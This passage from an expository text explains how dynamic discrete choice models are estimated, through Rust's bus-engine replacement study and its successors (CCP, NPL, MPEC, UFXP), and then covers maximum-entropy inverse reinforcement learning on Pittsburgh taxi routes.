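where the last derivative holds $V$ fixed. The matrix is the one from the Newton step, so the program has already done the hard part.

For the replacement cost the formula has a simple meaning. If $RC$ rises by a dollar, Zurcher loses a dollar each time he replaces an engine, so $\partial V/\partial RC$ is minus the discounted number of replacements he can expect to make. (He would also replace engines slightly less often, but since he was already choosing optimally, this has no first-order effect on the value.) A bus-month then contributes

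$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\big[d-\pi(\text{replace}|x)\big]\,\frac{\partial\big[Q(x,\text{replace})-Q(x,\text{keep})\big]}{\partial\theta}$$

to the gradient of the log-likelihood, where $d$ is 1 if Zurcher replaced the engine and 0 if he kept it. It is the gradient of an ordinary logit, except that the derivative on the right includes effects on the future.

Rust ran this on an IBM PC. Solving for the 90 values took about 60 seconds and two Newton–Kantorovich iterations. Evaluating the likelihood and its first derivatives on roughly 16,000 bus-months took another 180 seconds, for a total of 240 seconds per trial set of costs. Even in 1987, solving the dynamic programme took only a quarter of the time. A bus never moves up more than two bins in a month, so most entries in the transition matrix are zeros, and Rust could use this to halve the solution time.

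### Reading the choice probabilities from the data

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving for optimal behaviour. Policy iteration takes choice probabilities as input, and economists can estimate these from how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage. If he was behaving optimally, those frequencies approximate the optimal probabilities, so a single valuation step is enough. Economists call this the conditional choice probability (CCP) estimator.

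The method is most useful when the reward is linear in the unknown parameters, $r(s,a)=\sum_k\theta_k f_k(s,a)$, with known functions $f_k$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the estimated choice probabilities and set $\sigma=1$. The discounted total of each $f_k$ then satisfies

$$F_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'|s')\,F_k(s',a'),$$

and the discounted total of future shocks satisfies

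$$E(s,a)=\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'|s')\big[E(s',a')-\log\hat\pi(a'|s')\big].$$

Neither equation contains $\theta$. The economist solves each of them once, before the search begins, and from then on $Q(s,a)=\sum_k\theta_kF_k(s,a)+E(s,a)$ for any $\theta$. The choice probabilities become

$$\pi_\theta(a|s)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_k\theta_kF_k(s,a)+E(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\sum_k\theta_kF_k(s,b)+E(s,b)\big)}.$$

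This is McFadden's static logit, with the constructed regressors $F_k$ in place of fares and travel times, and with the coefficient on $E$ fixed at one. The log-likelihood is concave again, so any local maximum the search finds is also the global maximum.

Suppose Zurcher's operating cost is $\theta x$. Let $N(x,a)$ be the discounted number of replacements that he can expect to make if he takes action $a$ now, and $M(x,a)$ the discounted sum of the engine mileages in all the months to come. The logit is then

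$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{replace}|x)}{\pi(\text{keep}|x)}=-RC\,\Delta N(x)+\theta\,\Delta M(x)+\Delta E(x),$$

where $\Delta N$ is the number of extra replacements that result from replacing the engine today, $\Delta M$ is the engine mileage this saves and $\Delta E$ is the difference in future shocks. $\Delta N$ is normally less than one, because an engine that Zurcher replaces today is one he will not have to replace next year.

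A small example shows the arithmetic. An engine is either new or worn. A new engine costs nothing to run and is worn after a month. A worn engine costs $c$ for each month the manager keeps it, or he can pay $RC$ to have a new one next month. Let $\beta=0.9$, and suppose the records show that he replaces worn engines in 20% of months. Following those frequencies forever, replacing a worn engine today leads to 0.85 extra discounted replacements and saves 1.61 discounted months of running a worn engine, while the future shocks are worth 0.38 less. The log of the odds, $\log(0.2/0.8)$, is $-1.39$, so

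$$-1.39=-0.85\,RC+1.61\,c-0.38,$$

which gives $RC\approx1.19+1.90\,c$. Solving the soft Bellman equation at $c=1$ and $RC=3.09$ does return a replacement probability of 20%. With only one frequency to explain, the data fix one combination of the two costs. To separate them, the economist needs replacement frequencies at several levels of wear, as in the Madison records.

Those records also show the method's weakness. Zurcher replaced 60 engines and there are 90 bins, so at least 30 bins contain no replacements, and the raw frequencies put the probability of replacement there at zero. An economist has to smooth the frequencies first, for instance by assuming that the probability varies gradually with mileage, and the smoothing affects the constructed regressors and therefore the estimated costs.

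### Swapping the loops

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed a remedy in 2002, the nested pseudo-likelihood method (NPL). After a first round of Hotz and Miller's method, the estimated costs imply new choice probabilities, which are generally better than the smoothed frequencies because they come from the model. The economist uses them to construct new regressors, runs the logit again, and repeats. NFXP runs policy iteration to completion inside every step of the search for costs, whereas NPL runs a complete search for costs inside each step of policy iteration. This saves time because the logit searches take little computation and NPL does fewer of the valuation steps, which take much more.

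If the sequence converges, its limit satisfies the same conditions as the maximum of the NFXP likelihood in steps 3 to 5. It tends to converge quickly because $\partial V_\pi/\partial\pi=0$ at the optimal policy, so a small error in the choice probabilities has almost no effect on the value of following them. An error of 1% in $\hat\pi$ causes an error in $V$ of the order of 0.01%.

Rawat and Rust describe the Hotz–Miller estimator as less efficient than NFXP because of the noise in $\hat\pi$. This is true in small samples, but in large ones the logit version above loses no efficiency, because it is the first round of NPL and the flatness they cite applies to it. Further rounds are worth running mainly when data are scarce, as they are for the buses.

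The flatness disappears when several decision makers affect one another, as when firms decide whether to enter a market. Each firm's probabilities are optimal only for itself, so an error in them has a first-order effect on its rivals' values. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008) showed that NPL may then fail to converge, and proposed alternatives that can converge. In *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (first circulated in 2019, final version 2025), Dearing and Blevins restored the flatness by repeatedly updating all the players' values jointly with something close to a Newton step. Fukasawa (2026), in *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints*, extends the idea to a broader class of models and finds that one round is enough for full efficiency in large samples if the starting estimate is consistent.

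### The Bellman equation as a constraint

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, kept the exact likelihood but dropped the inner loop. They treat the values as additional unknowns and solve

$$\max_{\theta,\,V}\ \log L(\theta,V)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V=\Gamma_\theta(V).$$

This method is usually called MPEC, for mathematical programming with equilibrium constraints. For the buses, it searches over the 90 values as well as the few cost parameters. But the Bellman equation only has to hold at the end of the search, so the computer doesn't solve for exact values at trial cost parameters it will discard.

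Constrained optimization gives the same answer as NFXP. Zhang (2014) gives a short proof in lecture slides on *Constrained Optimization Approach to Estimation of Structural Models*. Any solution to the constrained problem satisfies the Bellman equation, so NFXP could also have reached it, and its likelihood cannot be higher than the NFXP maximum. The constrained maximum cannot be lower either, because the NFXP estimate and its corresponding values satisfy the constraint.

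Su and Judd also reported that MPEC was far faster. They simulated 250 data sets from the bus model, using one set of Rust's estimates as the true costs, and started each method from five different points on each data set, for a total of 1,250 runs per discount factor. At $\beta=0.995$, the average run took 111.6 seconds with NFXP and 0.14 seconds with MPEC.

Their version of NFXP relied entirely on successive approximation, however. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models"*, repeated the comparison with the Newton–Kantorovich steps that Rust had used in 1987. The working-paper version by Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) gives the details. Each data set had 6,000 bus-months and the model had 175 mileage bins. Average times per successful run, in seconds, were:

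| $\beta$ | NFXP, successive approximation (Su and Judd) | MPEC (Su and Judd) | NFXP with Newton steps (Iskhakov and colleagues) | MPEC (Iskhakov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 24.6 | 0.13 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| 0.985 | 43.2 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 0.995 | 111.6 | 0.14 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 0.9999 | – | – | 0.070 | 0.060 |

The two teams used different computers, so their times can be compared fairly only within each pair of columns. In the second pair, neither method is consistently faster. NFXP's running time no longer depends on $\beta$, as we would expect from the argument about constant errors.

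The iteration counts show that most of the saving came from the inner loop. At $\beta=0.995$, Su and Judd's NFXP needed nearly 750,000 rounds of successive approximation per run, or about 3,500 per likelihood evaluation. The Newton version needed about 12 rounds and four Newton steps per evaluation. The outer loop must have improved as well, because the Newton version evaluated the likelihood only 13 times per run instead of 215. But that 17-fold saving is much smaller than the 200-fold saving in the inner loop, even allowing for the fact that a Newton step takes more computation than a round of successive approximation.

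Rust was one of the comment's five authors and had an obvious interest in the result. But the team ran Su and Judd's own MPEC code, with a correction for numerical stability that Su had pointed out, and the comment merged two papers that separate groups had written independently. MPEC was just as sensitive to implementation. In Su and Judd's tests, a MATLAB version without exact second derivatives took 7.9 seconds at $\beta=0.995$, more than fifty times as long as the version in the table.

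Larger samples favour NFXP. With 60,000 bus-months and $\beta=0.9999$, NFXP took 0.17 seconds and MPEC took 0.63. In another experiment, each additional million observations added about 1 second to an NFXP run and 17.5 seconds to an MPEC run. The inner loop of NFXP does not use the data, whereas MPEC repeatedly processes the whole data set to compute derivatives for many unknowns. Iskhakov and colleagues still recommend MPEC to people with moderate samples who would rather not write a specialised solver. For them, the programming time saved is likely to matter more than a few hundredths of a second.

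### Taking the fixed points out of the search

Both sides of that dispute used rewards with very few parameters. A neural network reward can have thousands and is not linear in them, so Hotz and Miller's method loses its main attraction. In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) argue that CCP estimators avoid a nested fixed point only when the reward is linear, although economists commonly leave out that condition. With any other reward, each new $\theta$ changes the payoffs, and the economist has to recalculate the value of following $\hat\pi$.

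Their unnested fixed point estimator, UFXP, relies on a fact about weighted sums of values. Let $U_\theta(s)$ be the average payoff in state $s$ under $\hat\pi$, shocks included, and let $P$ be the transition matrix under $\hat\pi$. The values are $V=(I-\beta P)^{-1}U_\theta$. For any list of weights $w$,

$$w^\top V=\lambda^\top U_\theta,\qquad \lambda=w+\beta P^\top\lambda.$$

If $w(s)$ buses start in each state $s$, an economist can find their combined value in two ways. One is to work out the value of each state and add up over the buses. The other is to work out $\lambda$, the number of discounted bus-months the fleet will spend in each state, then multiply by the payoff there and add up over the states. Because $\lambda$ does not depend on $\theta$, the economist can compute it once and then try a different reward by taking a new weighted sum.

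The likelihood involves too many different combinations of values for this to help much. Oğuz and Bray therefore start from the log odds. In every state, an optimal agent's choice probabilities satisfy

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=r_\theta(s,a)-r_\theta(s,b)+\beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,b)\big]V(s'),$$

and $V$ enters this equation linearly. UFXP puts $\hat\pi$ on the left, adds up the equations from all the states with random weights, and repeats this with fresh weights until it has slightly more sums than there are parameters. Each sum needs one $\lambda$, which the computer finds in advance. The estimate is the $\theta$ that makes the squared discrepancies in these sums as small as possible.

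Using random weights loses some information. A second version, OUFXP, uses the first estimate to calculate the best weights and is asymptotically efficient. If the reward is linear, a single closed-form calculation replaces the search, according to *UFXP*, the documentation for econirl, a software package that includes the estimator.

Oğuz and Bray report that the time between two updates of a neural network's weights fell from hours to seconds. The speedup is especially useful because such a network can have many local optima, so a careful researcher starts the search from many points. With UFXP, searching from 1,000 starting points took 7.7 times as long as searching from one, because all of them share the same $\lambda$s. The same identity also speeds up NFXP, which then solves one linear system for its gradient instead of one for each parameter.

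The method is more sensitive than NPL to poor estimates of the choice probabilities. The estimated log odds are infinite in any bin where Zurcher never replaced an engine, so the probabilities must be smoothed. UFXP makes complicated rewards practical to estimate, but the equation for $\lambda$ still has one unknown for every state, so a problem with too many states to list needs a different approach.

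## What the bus estimates say about Zurcher's costs

Rust tried several shapes for the operating cost, but the results he discusses most use a straight line, $c(x)=0.001\,\theta x$, where $x$ counts 5,000-mile bins. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.9999, he had to estimate only the slope $\theta$ and the replacement cost $RC$ from the decisions. Both are in units of the shock scale because he set $\sigma=1$. The table gives his estimates for the 67 newer buses and the 37 buses from 1975, with standard errors (the typical sampling error of an estimate) in parentheses, and converts the estimates to dollars.

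| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| $RC$ | 11.727 (2.602) | 10.075 (1.582) |
| $\theta$ | 4.826 (1.792) | 2.293 (0.639) |
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Value of one unit | $810 | $746 |
| Rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| Extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles | $235 | $103 |

Only the ratios between costs can be inferred from Zurcher's choices, so converting the estimates to dollars requires other information. The garage's figures for an average replacement provide the conversion rate. If 11.727 units are worth $9,499, one unit is worth $810, and a slope of 4.826 thousandths of a unit is $3.91.

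Rust gives $3.75 for the newer buses and $1.70 for the older ones. The second figure matches his printed estimates to within a cent, but the first doesn't. His estimates with 175 narrower bins imply $3.87, so $3.75 is probably a mistake. The discrepancy matters little given the size of the standard errors.

The conversion also assumes that Zurcher counted only what the garage spent on replacing an engine. If he also counted the inconvenience of taking a bus off the road, all the other dollar figures would rise in proportion.

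At $810 per unit of utility, each monthly shock has a standard deviation of about $1,040. That is more than four times the extra monthly cost of running a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine. Mileage still affects the replacement decision because its effect on costs lasts for years, while each shock lasts only a month.

### Why the dearer engines went first

According to the estimates, Zurcher replaced the newer engines sooner, despite their higher price, because he expected their running costs to rise more than twice as fast.

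The threshold formula from the model without shocks shows roughly how large this effect is. With the estimated costs and average monthly mileages of about 3,500 and 3,100, it gives a best replacement point of about 290,000 miles for the newer buses and 367,000 for the older ones. If running costs on the newer buses had risen as slowly as on the 1975 buses, the more expensive engine would have raised their threshold to about 440,000 miles.

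The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The two slopes differ by only 1.3 standard errors. Rust also tested whether both groups could share the same parameters and rejected this with a likelihood ratio statistic of 85.5. (This statistic is twice the gap between the log-likelihoods of two models, so a large value means that the restricted model fits much worse.) But the test covers mileage probabilities as well as costs, and Rust's separate mileage estimates show that mileage accounts for 76.9 of the 85.5. The decisions contribute the other 8.6, which has a p-value of about 0.014, the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups shared the same parameters. Zurcher probably did treat the two kinds of bus differently, but the data give only an imprecise estimate of how much faster costs rose on the newer ones.

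### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

Rust estimated the model again for a myopic manager, who ignores the future ($\beta=0$), and compared the fit. Ferrall later repeated the tests with corrected mileage data.

| Myopic against forward-looking | Newer buses | 1975 buses | All 104 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, Rust | 4.760 | 3.746 | 12.782 |
| p-value | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.00035 |
| Likelihood ratio, Ferrall | 4.76 | 3.79 | 12.94 |
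| p-value | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.0003 |

Rust's table lists the pooled p-value as 0.0035, but a statistic of 12.782 implies 0.00035. The parallel table for 175 bins lists 0.00037 for nearly the same statistic, so a zero is almost certainly missing from 0.0035.

The pooled estimate forces both kinds of bus to have the same costs, which the data contradict, so the result is less decisive than it looks. It is fairer to combine the evidence by letting the costs differ and keeping a single discount factor. The first two statistics then add up to 8.5, with a p-value of about 0.004. This is still good evidence against myopia, provided that operating costs rise linearly.

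With a cubic cost function, the statistics fall to about 0.2 in each group, and the myopic model fits slightly better in the pooled sample. A myopic manager with suitably curved costs behaves almost exactly like a forward-looking one with linear costs. Rust acknowledges in a footnote that $\beta$ cannot be inferred from the decisions without prior knowledge of the reward.

Rust's better argument is that the myopic model's cost estimates are implausible. If Zurcher ignored the future, monthly operating costs would have to rise by about $126 per 5,000 miles on the newer buses and $70 on the older ones to explain the same replacements. A newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Anyone who has seen a garage's accounts would reject that figure, but they would be relying on knowledge about buses that the replacement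 records don't contain.

The two models also differ in their hazards, the probabilities of replacement at a given mileage. For the 1975 buses with linear costs, the forward-looking hazard rises gently and flattens out at about 7% a month at 450,000 miles, where the myopic hazard is over 20% and still rising. No engine in the sample reached that mileage, and observations are already scarce beyond 300,000. In a bin with a single bus, the raw hazard is either 0 or 1, depending on whether Zurcher replaced the engine.

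Even with linear costs, Rust could not estimate $\beta$ precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 or 0.999999, which correspond to annual interest rates of about 27% and 0.001%, barely changed the likelihood or the other estimates. This is because a higher $RC$ and a lower $\beta$ both make Zurcher wait longer to replace an engine. With a lower $\beta$, he gives less weight to the savings from a new one. When Rust tried to estimate both parameters at once, a change in one could largely offset a change in the other, and the computer search had numerical problems.

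Rust's estimate of $\beta$ also tended towards 1. He suggests that this could be due to rounding error, or that Zurcher was minimising his long-run average cost per month. As $\beta$ approaches 1, minimising $(1-\beta)$ times the discounted sum of costs becomes the same as minimising that average.

The cost estimates also depend on other assumptions about preferences. In the standard model, Zurcher does not care whether he learns about an uncertain future cost early or late if he cannot act on the information. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, dropped this assumption and also allowed him to dislike risk. They fixed $\beta$ at 0.9, noting that it is hard to estimate, and held the replacement cost at about $8,000 in every version. Their estimate of how fast maintenance costs rise was 0.021 with preferences like those in the original model,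 0.033 with risk aversion added, and 0.108 in the most general version. The log-likelihood improved only from −301.6 to −299.4 across these versions.

Lu and colleagues reject the standard treatment of time, but only at the 10% level (p = 0.097), so the records give little basis for choosing between models whose cost slopes differ by a factor of five.

### Ferrall's replication

A 2021 working paper by Ferrall briefly cast doubt on the myopia result. Ferrall re-estimated the model for the 1975 buses from the raw records and found slightly different mileage data. The likelihood ratio fell from 3.746 to 3.099 and the p-value rose from 0.053 to 0.078, which meant "weaker support" for what Rust had called a clear rejection of myopia.

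By the time the paper was published in 2023, Ferrall had traced the discrepancy to an extra mileage bin that the original program counted after each replacement. With that corrected, the p-values were "essentially the same" as the originals in all six tests (three samples, two bin widths each). The correction lowers the likelihoods of the myopic and forward-looking models by nearly the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changes.

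With 90 bins, the replication's forward-looking cost estimates oddly match the original ones to every printed digit, although the data have changed. Ferrall mentions that the search stopped making progress while the gradient was still large, so it may not have reached the new maximum. With 175 bins, the estimates shifted a little, but the test statistics were still within 0.15 of the originals. The replication therefore supports the original calculations, but it keeps the linear cost function, so it doesn't test whether a myopic Zurcher with nonlinear costs would explain the records equally well.

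### Did the odometer tell the economist enough?

Under conditional independence, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once the current mileage is known. Rust tested this by adding last month's decision to the choice formula. He could reject the assumption for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and for all 104 buses together (p = 0.000004), but not for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15).

Rust's explanation is that buses differ in lasting ways that the model leaves out. If one bus always has higher hidden costs than another, its shocks will be correlated from month to month, and pooling dissimilar buses makes the problem worse. He suggests dividing the fleet into more uniform groups.

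The clean result for the 1975 buses is only mildly reassuring, because Zurcher replaced engines so rarely that last month's decision was nearly always to keep the engine and contains little information about its hidden condition. If an engine leaked oil in both March and April and he kept it both months, the leak would hardly show up in this test.

The test statistics for the myopic model are 27.1 for the newer buses, 33.2 for the 1975 buses and 60.3 for the pooled sample. They nearly equal the numbers of engines Zurcher replaced in these samples (27, 33 and 60), probably because of how the test is computed. Values this large would normally reject the model decisively, but here they provide little evidence about myopia or conditional independence. The test uses only the months right after a replacement, when the engine is new and the model puts the probability of another replacement near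 zero. Each of these $n$ months therefore contributes nearly the same tiny amount $t$. If the program estimates the variance from the squares of these contributions, the statistic is about $(nt)^2/(nt^2)=n$, however small $t$ is.

Rust also tested the model's assumption that monthly mileage is unpredictable and found that it was false. A bus that covered 1,000 more miles than usual last month tends to cover about 420 more this month, other things being equal. After he sorted mileage into bins, the effect was no longer significant at the 1% level, and he used the binned data.

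Later econometricians have looked for ways to allow for lasting differences without specifying them. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) compares pairs of histories in which any permanent difference affects both probabilities equally and cancels out. For example, both histories might contain one replacement, with one coming a month later than the other. But in a model with two actions whose payoffs depend on the time since the last switch, if the agent looks ahead, the comparison recovers only one step of that dependence, at the last duration where an extra month still changes the payoff.

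### Zurcher looks at the curves

Rust tested each shape of the cost function against a model with a separate cost for each of the 90 bins and could not reject any of the shapes, so the tests did not help him choose. The shapes imply much the same behaviour up to about 300,000 miles. Beyond that, the hazard rises sharply under the cubic cost function, but under the quadratic one it falls after 350,000 miles, as it would if engines became safer with age.

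Rust rejected the quadratic cost function because he did not believe that the replacement hazard should ever fall. He asked Zurcher which of the remaining hazard curves best described his replacement decisions. Zurcher picked the curves from the linear and square root cost functions, which level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. Zurcher also said that monthly maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. This is plausible because mechanics replace parts as they fail, so an engine with 400,000 miles on it contains many much newer parts.

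Zurcher's answer is useful because it concerns the mileages at which the records run out, and it counts against both the steep myopic curve and the cubic one. But he was describing his own habits, and how often he replaces engines cannot by itself establish what costs he had in mind. His remark about maintenance is more direct evidence of those costs, though he put no dollar figure on it.

### The demand for engines

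Rust used the estimated costs to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. For each value of $RC$, he solved the model again and calculated how often Zurcher would replace a bus's engine in the long run. Annual demand is 12 times the number of buses times the monthly probability of replacement, averaged over the long-run distribution of mileage.

At current prices, the model for the 1975 buses predicts an average mileage at replacement of 287,892, which implies about 0.13 replacement engines per bus per year. The actual average was 257,336. Rust notes that the prediction is within half a standard deviation of this figure, but that standard deviation measures the spread of individual replacements, and an average over 33 of them should be closer to the prediction. Part of the gap arises because the actual average excludes the five buses still on their first engines in May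 1985.

Rust could not have estimated the demand curve directly from past data, because engine prices had hardly varied. A plot of purchases against prices would be a small cluster of points, and almost any curve could pass through it. The myopic and forward-looking curves cross at that cluster, at $4,343, the actual cost of parts for a 1975 engine (Rust's plot excludes labour). The myopic model predicts more purchases than the forward-looking model at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

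The threshold formula shows why. For a myopic manager with linear costs, the threshold is proportional to $RC$, so doubling the replacement cost doubles the mileage at which he replaces an engine and halves the number of engines he buys. For a manager with $\beta$ close to 1, the threshold grows roughly with the square root of $RC$, so doubling the cost raises the threshold by about 41% and cuts purchases by about 29%. His threshold rises less because he takes into account the running costs that build up in every month of waiting. Shocks make these figures approximate, but the difference in sensitivity remains.

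A company planning for a rise in engine prices would therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which model it used, even though the two models describe Zurcher's past decisions in nearly the same way. The choice between them depends on the linear cost function and on which maintenance costs are believable. Rust could not check either curve against a large price change because his data had no year with one.

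## Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Rust's taste shocks let an economist estimate a cost from how often Zurcher paid it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the same inverse problem without shocks. They assumed that the expert always takes the best action and that the observer knows how actions change the state. They found that even under these assumptions, many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

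Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. Whatever the expert does, today's reward is the same, so the observed action $a^*$ is optimal if it leads to next states that are at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a^*)\,V(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equation. If the reward is zero everywhere, every value is zero and all the inequalities hold, so anything the expert does is optimal. Any constant reward also satisfies the condition, as does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it.

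However, perfect behaviour gives us only inequalities. We could infer from the commuters' shares how much more the car was worth than the bus, but if a driver always takes the motorway, we can infer only that it is no worse than the alternatives. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from other policies. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, but there is no particular reason to assume that someone who prefers the motorway prefers it by as much as possible.

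### Matching features

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) set the more modest goal of making a machine perform as well as the expert, even if it never found the expert's reward. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. They could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors.

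They assumed that the reward is linear in known features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. This is also the case that suits Hotz and Miller's method best. With a linear reward, the value of a policy is the dot product of $\theta$ and the expected discounted totals of the features. A machine that collects the same feature totals as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. If $\theta$ has length at most one and the two lists of totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$.

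Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of policies and finds the weights under which the expert beats all of them by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin is small. The machine can then match the expert by drawing one policy from the list at random before each trip and following it to the end. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

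Matching features also doesn't determine how drivers behave. Suppose three roads of 4, 5 and 6 miles connect two places, distance is the only feature, and drivers travel 4.8 miles on average. They would match that average if 20% took the shortest road and 80% the middle one, or if 60% took the shortest and 40% the longest. Both mixtures earn the same average under any reward proportional to miles, even though nobody takes the middle road in the second.

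An observer who assumes that the drivers in this example are optimal would have to conclude, wrongly, that they do not care about distance. With any negative weight on miles, the best policy is always to take the 4-mile road, and with any positive weight it is always to take the 6-mile one. An average of 4.8 miles is optimal only if the weight is zero.

### One distribution over routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the mixtures using a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, they used the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the observed features. Any other matching distribution would favour some routes over others without a basis in those features.

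On a road network each action has a certain outcome, so a route $\tau$ is simply a sequence of road segments. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along it and $\bar f$ the average totals in the data. The problem is

$$\max_P\ -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)=\bar f,\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)=1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the features and a multiplier $\mu$ to the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot f(\tau)-\mu=0$, and therefore

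$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. This is McFadden's static logit with whole routes as the options, but the maximum-entropy derivation doesn't assume a hidden shock.

For the three roads, a weight of $-0.305$ a mile reproduces the average of 4.8 miles. The shares are then 44%, 32% and 24%, and each extra mile makes a road 26% less likely. The weight is now negative, as one would expect, and the method works even if drivers do not choose optimally.

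The sum $Z(\theta)$ can be infinite, since a driver could circle a block any number of times before arriving. Negative rewards don't guarantee that it converges. In a network with three ways onward from every segment, the number of routes roughly triples with each additional segment. If every segment has reward $-c$, each additional segment also multiplies a route's weight by $e^{-c}$, so the sum converges only if $c$ exceeds $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

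### The drivers, the roads and the rival models

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS positions from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, at all times of day. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The team fitted the sparse positions to a road map and split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of these because they had fewer than ten road segments, went round in circles or were too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, to estimate the weights and the other 7,403 for testing.

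The states were the map's more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were the 900,000 transitions between them. Each destination was a state where costs stopped. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver weighs roads and turns the same way wherever he is going, so they could use trips to different places to estimate one set of weights.

The model described each route with 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road, in each speed band and on roads with each number of lanes, and the times the driver went straight or made a left, right, hard left or hard right turn. During estimation, the team calculated probabilities over a class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all possible paths, to save computation and limit circling.

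They compared the result with three other approaches. The simplest predicted the fastest route from the speed of each road, without learning from the drivers. Maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues published in 2006, looks for weights under which the demonstrated routes score better than the alternatives by a clear margin. It predicts a route but gives no probabilities.

The remaining alternative was an action-based model that applies the softmax rule at each junction. Its formula looks much like Rust's, but $Q$ is the value of following the single best route afterwards, which changes the predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. At A, the driver chooses between the separate route and the shared stretch. Their best continuations are equally good, so the model gives each option a probability of 50%, and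 each of the two routes on the shared stretch gets 25%. Maximum entropy gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

On the way back, if all three routes separate at B, the action-based model also gives each a probability of one third. Its probabilities thus depend on where the roads fork, even when the rewards are the same in both directions. Rust's soft $Q$ avoids this in the example by adding $\log 2$ to the value of the shared stretch for its two good continuations, which raises the probability of taking that stretch to two thirds.

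### What the scores measure

For each test trip, Ziebart and colleagues gave the models the true origin and destination and asked for a single route.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
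| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The 78.79% is an average overlap in distance, not the share of trips predicted correctly, so a prediction that gets half a route right still contributes 50%. The 52.98% is the share of trips for which the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance. The model was given each trip's destination, so neither figure measures how often it can predict where a cab is going.

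The last column gives the log probability that each model assigned to the routes the drivers actually took. Ziebart and colleagues call these training routes in the text but withheld routes in the table's caption, so it is unclear whether this score tests prediction. If the logarithms are natural, the typical route had a probability of about 1 in 940 under maximum entropy and 1 in 2,700 under the action-based model. If the team also used the restricted class of good paths to compute the score, the maximum-entropy model had fewer routes over which to spread its probability, which may explain part of this gap.

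All of the maximum-entropy model's leads were significant at the 1% level, but they were not large. Simply predicting the fastest route matched 72% of the distance, and the action-based weights came within about one percentage point of the maximum-entropy weights. Since the two sets of weights predicted routes almost equally well, accuracy on this measure is weak evidence that either set describes what the drivers wanted.

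The maximum-entropy model compares more favourably with models that have no reward. A follow-up, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the same taxi data to model how drivers' choices depend on context. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues) reports that adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion raised the two route scores to 82.6% and 61.0%. Models that predicted each turn from how often drivers had made it before, given the destination, scored about 62% and 30%, and matched ten percentage points less distance than the fastest route did.

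Tabulating past behaviour works badly here, even though the roads have not changed, because most combinations of junction and destination appear rarely or never in the records. Using the same reward for all destinations lets records of trips to the airport improve predictions of trips to the university.

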